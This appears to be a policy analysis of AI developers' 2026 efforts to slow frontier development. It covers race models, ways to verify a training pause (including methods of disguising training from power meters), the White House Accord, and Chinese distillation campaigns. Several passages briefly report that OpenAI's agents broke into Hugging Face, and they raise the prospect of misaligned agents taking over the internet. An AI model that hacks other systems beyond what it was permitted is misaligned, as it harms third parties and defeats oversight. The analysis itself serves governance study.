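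In the middle range, the firms prefer pacing but could get stuck racing. A leader that slows down to invite its rival to do the same takes a risk, though possibly a small one. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that briefly slows against a rival that always races, then resumes racing as soon as the rival catches up, ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

In the paper's next case, new models stay hidden inside a company for a fixed time before release. A cheating firm can race during that time while its rival, unaware, keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival finds out, the cheating firm has a lasting lead. In the middle range, if the hazard also stays below a certain limit, pacing survives only if the delay before release is short enough.

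In the same example, the paper's formula puts the longest tolerable detection lag at about 5% of the average time a race would take to end in disaster if the constant hazard is 0.6, and about 55% if it is 0.9. Secrecy does the most damage when the firms see just enough danger to prefer pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an independent evaluator of frontier models, such as METR, working inside the company. The outside evaluators promised in September 2026 could fill this role, provided that rivals learned what they found. However, the analysis assumes that hidden models pose no danger until release, which is doubtful because OpenAI's July break-in happened during an internal test.

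Revealing how capable a rival is can also backfire. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) studies two competitors that trade safety for performance. They compete less if they learn they are far apart, but give up more safety if they learn they are close. Open information makes the race more dangerous when a tiny lead decides the winner, and often safer when luck plays a larger part. Armstrong and colleagues found openness harmful partly because the slightest lead always wins in their model. An agreement to stop may only require revealing whether a rival is training, not how good its models are.

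### What an outsider can see

Some forms of restraint are easier to see than others. If a company stops offering a model to the public, its customers know the same day, but outsiders can't see whether its own staff still use it. They also can't see whether staff use a model the company has withheld from release. To check a pause in training, inspectors have to determine whether the company is using its chips for training or for something else.

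Electricity use may reveal whether a data centre is training a model or serving users. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving users produces no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second. Using five minutes of readings, this method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

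They also tried eight ways of disguising a training run. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this kind of disguise also took two to four times the normal computing power to reach the same result.

A lag of a few days is far shorter than the eight weeks that twenty actors could tolerate in the less forgiving column above, so detection speed need not limit the size of an agreement when the site is known and has a meter. The evidence is thin, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre of this kind. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm, and the meter can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

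An agreement to limit models' capabilities would be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Evaluators can't yet keep up with what new models can do, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's guide to verification, *Summary* (2026). The simplest rule to verify is a complete shutdown of a site. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat this as the last resort when inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing. If only one model is shut down and the site keeps running, inspectors can't be sure the model is no longer in use, because someone can copy its file.

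### Sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors can only use meters at data centres they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because such sites need unusually large cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test they cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

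Sales and ownership records help with detection because they link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. An actor that carefully hid a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would have about a sixth of the computing power that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five large American developers, was using at the end of 2025. Its operator probably couldn't overtake the leaders while they were racing, but might if they stopped for long enough. The computing power needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve, so smaller sites become worth finding, more actors can break the agreement, and enforcement costs more.

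Some proposals already call for monitoring very small computing clusters. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100 chips. Nobody could find clusters that small from the air.

New chips are easier to track than chips already in use. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow every chip from those few factories, and having more developers buying them wouldn't make this harder.

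### How the work grows

Every additional site needs a meter and someone to investigate its alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these are not AI sites, but inspectors might have to rule them out. If each site had a meter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day, the sites above 10 megawatts would produce roughly 120 to 480 false alarms a year. Metering every site above 0.1 megawatts would raise that to roughly 3,700 to 11,000.

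The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Checking the largest data centres would be a job of similar size, but checking all the small ones would be a bigger job than any international body now does. Staffing could be a problem even for the larger sites, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

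The number of parties affects who does the inspecting. If every pair makes its own inspection arrangement, two parties need one, four need six, ten need 45 and twenty need 190. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that professional inspectors from an international body appear in 4.9% of the two-party cases and 47.4% of those with more parties. With a central body, each new party adds one arrangement instead of one for every existing party. The body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

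The number of developers can differ from the number of sites to inspect and the number of parties to an agreement. In a treaty between states, one state's signature could cover several developers, but that state may not control every data centre on its soil. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and found that building a data centre locally doesn't ensure local control if a foreign company runs it. An inspector might then need consent from both the host state and the operator's home government.

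Much of the equipment for this still has to be built. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort to build and install special hardware. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry start by building one fully verifiable data centre. Until such tools exist, a large group would depend on whistleblowers, satellites and intelligence agencies, and its smaller members may have little access to the last two.

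Even a confirmed breach leads to a penalty, or to the others rejoining the race, only if somebody acts on it. Under past treaties, states have tended not to demand a special inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore suggest that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no member has to make an accusation.

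## The attempt by leading American developers to slow down together in 2026

During 2026 the heads of the leading American AI developers went from saying they would accept a joint pause to signing a joint safety document at the White House. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a few leading developers can hold back together. They agreed quickly and in public, but by early December no agreed limit on the speed of development was publicly known.

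### Conditional offers, January to July

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei spoke in favour of a pause that everyone would join. A developer can safely offer to join such a pause even if it expects the others to refuse, because it gives up nothing until they accept.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to explicitly call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios. The company wanted the option of a pause but did not propose starting one. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought the temptation to cheat would be enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

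The American developers could not have met these conditions by themselves, however few there were, because Anthropic wanted labs in other countries to stop too. Anthropic also had a mixed record of holding back alone. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz, it had retreated from an earlier internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. The company attributed the retreat to a political climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

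On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

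Support varied a good deal between companies. The table shows a count from the first evening, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The staff numbers are rough figures from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

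Many Meta employees signed too, but SpaceXAI's were conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed because the statement separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, and because it did not commit them to a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement understated the danger by not committing to such a view.

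### Nine hours on 12 September

On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the technology, Amodei published a plan for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

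His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

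Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that a company had done so, not halting training or technical progress.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay within an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI after two and a half hours, and Hassabis after nine. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. The table combines that day's statements with those that *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) collected over the next few days.

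| Executive | What he endorsed | What he promised | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Slower growth in capabilities, with agreed limits | Evaluators inside Anthropic | How much Anthropic would slow down if others did not |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei's view ("Dario is right") | Nothing specific | Every practical question |
| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing, and federal safety standards | Evaluators inside OpenAI; no share offering in 2026 | How much slower |
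| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the plan | Nothing specific | The details, which he said "need working through" |

The four men may have meant different things by pacing. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work and monitoring are costly. The slowdown Altman described is whatever delay the safety work causes. Rivals could not check whether a developer had slowed down in this sense, because nobody outside the company knows how fast it would otherwise have gone.

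David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements would look like a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. But a developer can sincerely want a joint limit and still refuse to slow down alone, so a refusal would not have proved that this was their motive.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the academic Dave Karpf accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting Amodei set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A joint slowdown does suit whoever is ahead, because it preserves each developer's market share. That gives Anthropic a second motive for slowing down, but it doesn't affect whether slowing down would make AI safer.

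### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed for the developers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the developers their chips, also signed. The five developers are the ones whose computing power Epoch AI estimated, so no large American developer stayed out.

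Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
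- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says these steps might one day become law, but it creates no legal duties or penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of these practices, and quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A pact on restraint would need a different principle, because how far one developer can hold back depends on the others.

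Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his administration saw it as proof that an industry divided over safety could govern itself. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The administration has long argued that light regulation helps innovation and keeps the United States ahead of China.

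One advantage of this approach was speed. Every large American developer signed the Accord within three weeks of Amodei's essay, including SpaceXAI and Meta, which had promised nothing specific on 12 September. Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time. Amodei signed too, but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

### Why audits leave the incentive to race in place

Gan applied his model of competing labs to the Accord and concluded that the Accord would not slow the labs down. Audits do not change what a lab gains by finishing early, so the threshold for accepting a month's delay stays at 8.3% when three labs are racing, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

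Audits might still make labs put more effort into safety. To see how much that could help, Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety research.

| Safety share | Research share when labs race | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

More safety research lowers the danger, but the labs respond by racing harder. If they had kept their research share at 50% while raising safety to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 46% under Gan's equations. Speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. The labs speed up because a delay removes less danger when development is already safer, which gives them less reason to wait. They also speed up if audits make safety research more productive instead of more plentiful, and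 this cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

These figures depend on all the assumptions behind the 75%, and a fivefold increase in safety research is far more than anyone promised in the Accord. Gan also notes that his model cannot be used to assess how well the monitoring and oversight would work. In his model, labs choose one speed at the start and keep to it, whereas a real auditor might find something alarming in a particular AI model and persuade the board to hold it back. The Accord could therefore lead labs to hold back individual models without slowing the race in general.

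The Accord also does little to shorten the detection lag. Its auditors check a company's safety controls and report to that company's board, and the company need not publish the results, so a rival would not learn whether it was still training. A joint limit could be much easier to sustain if outside evaluators told rivals what they found.

### What followed, October to December

Anthropic kept the one firm promise it had made on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators.

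Releases showed no sign of a slowdown. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had stronger models on Artificial Analysis' index in November than in early autumn. But the developers may have done much of the training for these models before September, so the releases are delayed and imperfect evidence of how fast they were working that autumn.

Training plans are somewhat better evidence. OpenAI resumed its halted training two days after the Accord, and Anthropic planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model in November. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.

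Amodei then announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, but customers kept access to the existing ones.

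Under the last of the new measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is aimed at *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, and that he called Anthropic's own steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

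Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for how inadequate he found the 14-day wait. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of its Claude models to reach a decisive level of capability, which would mean 84 days of waiting in total. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait for permission to use the new one.

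The six-week delay is a larger concession, but its effect is still small under Gan's formula. If Anthropic were one of three equal labs and finished six weeks late, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 31.1%. Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

None of this is joint restraint. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic wants other companies to do the same, but Anthropic did not make its delay conditional on theirs. Eleven weeks after calling for agreed limits on speed, Amodei was proposing legislation to limit speed and listing what his company had done unilaterally. He would probably have mentioned an agreement with his rivals if he had one. The companies could still have a private understanding, but it would be fragile if nobody could verify it.

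His aims had also narrowed. In January he had agreed with Hassabis about a pause that everyone would join, but in November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

### China, investors, the law and the White House

The developers had reasons to keep going that were unrelated to their number. American executives and officials mention China most often. Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, Chinese projects would pull ahead. That still leaves room for a short joint slowdown. Even if the lead were only six months, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of it. Fear of China therefore can't fully explain why the American developers didn't agree on any limit.

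Pressure from investors is a weaker explanation than it seems. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, which is a strong reason to keep growing. But OpenAI responded to the same pressures by postponing its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Investors also did not punish Anthropic for a modest delay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced the delay, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the price had fallen below its starting level the week before, and investors may be less forgiving of a year's delay than of six weeks.

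Antitrust law could explain why the companies did not agree on a limit on how fast they developed AI, even if they wanted one. Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own or letting in evaluators, and Anthropic did both.

The White House probably mattered most. Earlier in the summer the administration had shown that it could hold back models from more than one developer. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own, as Nolan reports. The government could have given the companies legal protection for an agreement or imposed the same limit on all of them. Trump instead resisted new rules and told the industry to police itself. Without government support,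 the developers had no protection from antitrust suits and no outside party to enforce an agreement, so none of them could be sure that the others would be held to it.

These explanations are hard to separate because the administration refused to regulate partly to stay ahead of China, and its refusal left the legal obstacle in place.

### How much the small number helped

Events earlier in 2026 explain the speed of the September endorsements better than the small number of companies does. The small number made a quick response easier, since three executives could answer one essay within nine hours and six could meet at the White House, both of which would have been harder for twenty. But Hassabis and Amodei already ran two of the same companies in January, when nothing followed from their remarks. By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, AI was visibly speeding up its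 own development, and politicians were threatening to act. A shared scare like this can move a large group as well as a small one. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

The Accord fits a pattern that Barrett found in environmental treaties. A treaty can attract many parties if it requires little more than they would do anyway, but a demanding treaty keeps few members. All five large American developers signed the Accord, which consisted partly of things they already did. No two of them are known to have agreed on a limit that would have slowed them down.

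Outside auditing did spread quickly. Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would follow, and within three weeks all five developers had accepted some form of outside audit. Amodei describes how competition for staff can spread such practices. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety measures, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the measure. This should work best when a few employers compete for the same researchers, and it would reward restraint in a way that the contest models leave out.

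Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is at the same time drawing its rivals into a race for capability. Also, giving an evaluator a badge and a laptop doesn't set a company back by weeks, so the spread of audits is little reason to expect a six-week delay to spread too. As of early December, Anthropic's rivals had had only a few days to respond. If one of them announces a comparable delay before Anthropic starts its next training run in January, that will be the first sign that a leading developer can get the others to slow down by going first.

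## Distillation, released weights and the lead over followers

If the large American developers agreed to pause, the pause could last only until someone outside the agreement caught up. The closest outsiders include Chinese companies that release the weights of their models. They are a few months behind, and some of their progress comes from copying the American developers. How long a pause could last therefore depends on the size of that gap and on how fast the followers would progress with nothing new to copy.

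### How distillation works

A developer that wants to copy a stronger model, called the *teacher*, sends it a large number of questions and tasks and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the *student*, to write the same answers. Training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

The teacher's answer consists of T short pieces of text, and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the student assigns to those pieces, each given the question and the pieces before it. The loss would be zero if the student were certain to reproduce the teacher's answer exactly.

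Developers often distill their own models into smaller versions that are cheaper to run. An outsider usually gets only the teacher model's finished text, whereas a developer copying its own model can also use the probability that the teacher gave to every alternative. Outsiders make up for some of the missing information by collecting the teacher's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to an answer. Anthropic now shows Claude's users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to make such transcripts less useful for distillation.

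A teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, or write practice tasks, as Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

The student model can learn more than the copied text covers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. The likely reason is that general reasoning helps with almost every task. Distillation does not transfer safeguards against misuse, a point OpenAI has made to the US Congress, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

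Nobody has published a full account of the resources needed to copy a model, but data from Epoch AI give some idea of how much computing power copying saves. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, or 11 times as many. Better training methods could account for some of the difference. The figure for a distilled model also leaves out the computing power used to train the model it learned from.

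### The copying campaigns of 2026

In a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American labs, The News reported. Eleven days later Anthropic accused three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that open accounts under false identities.

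In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million and named seven Chinese companies. The table shows the five for which it gave totals, with daily averages calculated from Anthropic's figures.

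| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Of the other two companies, SenseTime bought transcripts through middlemen, and MiniMax apparently set up its own reseller to collect them.

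The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, Moonshot did it in under eleven weeks, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and analysts were already comparing Kimi K3 with the best closed models by 21 August.

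China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported the ministry's reply alongside Anthropic's September accusations. The accused companies have said less. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba had not replied to China's Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

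Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind the figures. The agencies' advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025 and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. Still, Anthropic's account is detailed, and the ministry's defence of distillation as normal practice is hardly a denial that it took place. It is harder to tell how much the copying helped, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

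### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to find how much earlier a closed model first reached the same test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with an Artificial Analysis index whose scale stays the same over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

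Other estimates use different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updates a figure from the previous October using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR data on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person would take. Two estimates cover hacking, one from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the other from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another test, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built furniture.

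| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, general index | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general index | 4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture photographs | 7 months |
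| Barry, autumn 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open-weight models, general index | 3 months |

Chinese models as a group, including closed ones, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

The lag has varied without clearly shrinking. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. The leaders' head start therefore depends partly on which week they stop.

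Forecasts that the gap would soon close have not done well. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line through the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average gap over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. According to Mozilla, the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a follower that relies on copying will tend to slow down as it gets close to its teacher.

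Public scores could also mislead in either direction. The leaders may reach a score internally long before they release a model, which would make their real lead longer than it appears. Followers may do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that copied models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International. Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6 at 152, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, at 158, with a range of 155 to 166.

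### How long a lead would last

The *lead* is the time a follower would need, at the leaders' pace, to reach the leaders' present capability. If the leaders stop and a follower advances at a fraction f of their earlier pace, it catches up after

time to catch up = lead / f

If the leaders stop advancing, a follower 6 months behind catches up in 6 months at the leaders' former pace, or in 20 months at 30% of that pace.

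| Lead | Follower at the leaders' pace | Follower at half the pace | Follower at 0.3 of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 23 months |

The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would use up almost half of a 93-day lead if every leader adopted it and Moonshot kept going at the leaders' pace. If Moonshot moved at 30% of that pace, the delay would use up about 14% of the lead.

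However, followers would not run out of things to copy on the day the leaders stopped training. The leaders' latest models would still be on sale, and followers could go on learning from them. Suppose that copying lets a follower advance at the leaders' old pace until it is c months behind, and that after this it has only its own research. Then

time to catch up = (lead − c) + c / f

With a lead of 6 months and f equal to 0.3, the result depends heavily on how close copying can bring the follower.

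| How close copying brings the follower | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| All the way | 6 months |
| 2 months behind | 11 months |
| 4 months behind | 15 months |
| No further than it already is | 20 months |

A developer that pauses training but keeps selling its best model lets followers continue to train their own models on its outputs. Switching the model off, or never releasing it, prevents this, although followers keep any transcripts they have already collected. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it has never opened to the general public. Switching a model off costs a developer far more income than pausing training does, but it may preserve more of the developer's lead.

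The number of followers matters less than the speed of the fastest one. Suppose each follower's pace is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 of the leader's. On average, a single follower then moves at 0.3 of the leader's pace, the fastest of five at 0.43 and the fastest of twenty at 0.48. At those paces, a 6-month lead lasts 20, 14 and 12.5 months respectively. Followers that release their weights and methods can also build on each other's work, so a group may move faster than any member would alone.

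### How much of the followers' progress is their own

The formula depends on f, which nobody has measured. We can't infer f from the steady lag of a few months, because a follower that copied everything and one that matched the leaders' pace through its own research would both stay about the same distance behind. Their lags would differ only if all the leaders stopped releasing better models at once, which has not happened so far.

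Both American accounts imply that copying matters a lot. Anthropic wrote in February that the accused companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models, and the agencies' phrase "critical core" is stronger. If more than half of a follower's pace came from copying, f would be below 0.5 and a 6-month lead would last more than a year. But neither Anthropic nor the agencies gave a number, and both had reasons to emphasise the copying. Anthropic, for example, used it to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

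The followers' own behaviour is better evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours, evidently expecting to learn more from it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs. Losing access to the leaders' models may therefore also slow some of what looks like a follower's own research. But followers now have strong models of their own that could do much of this work.

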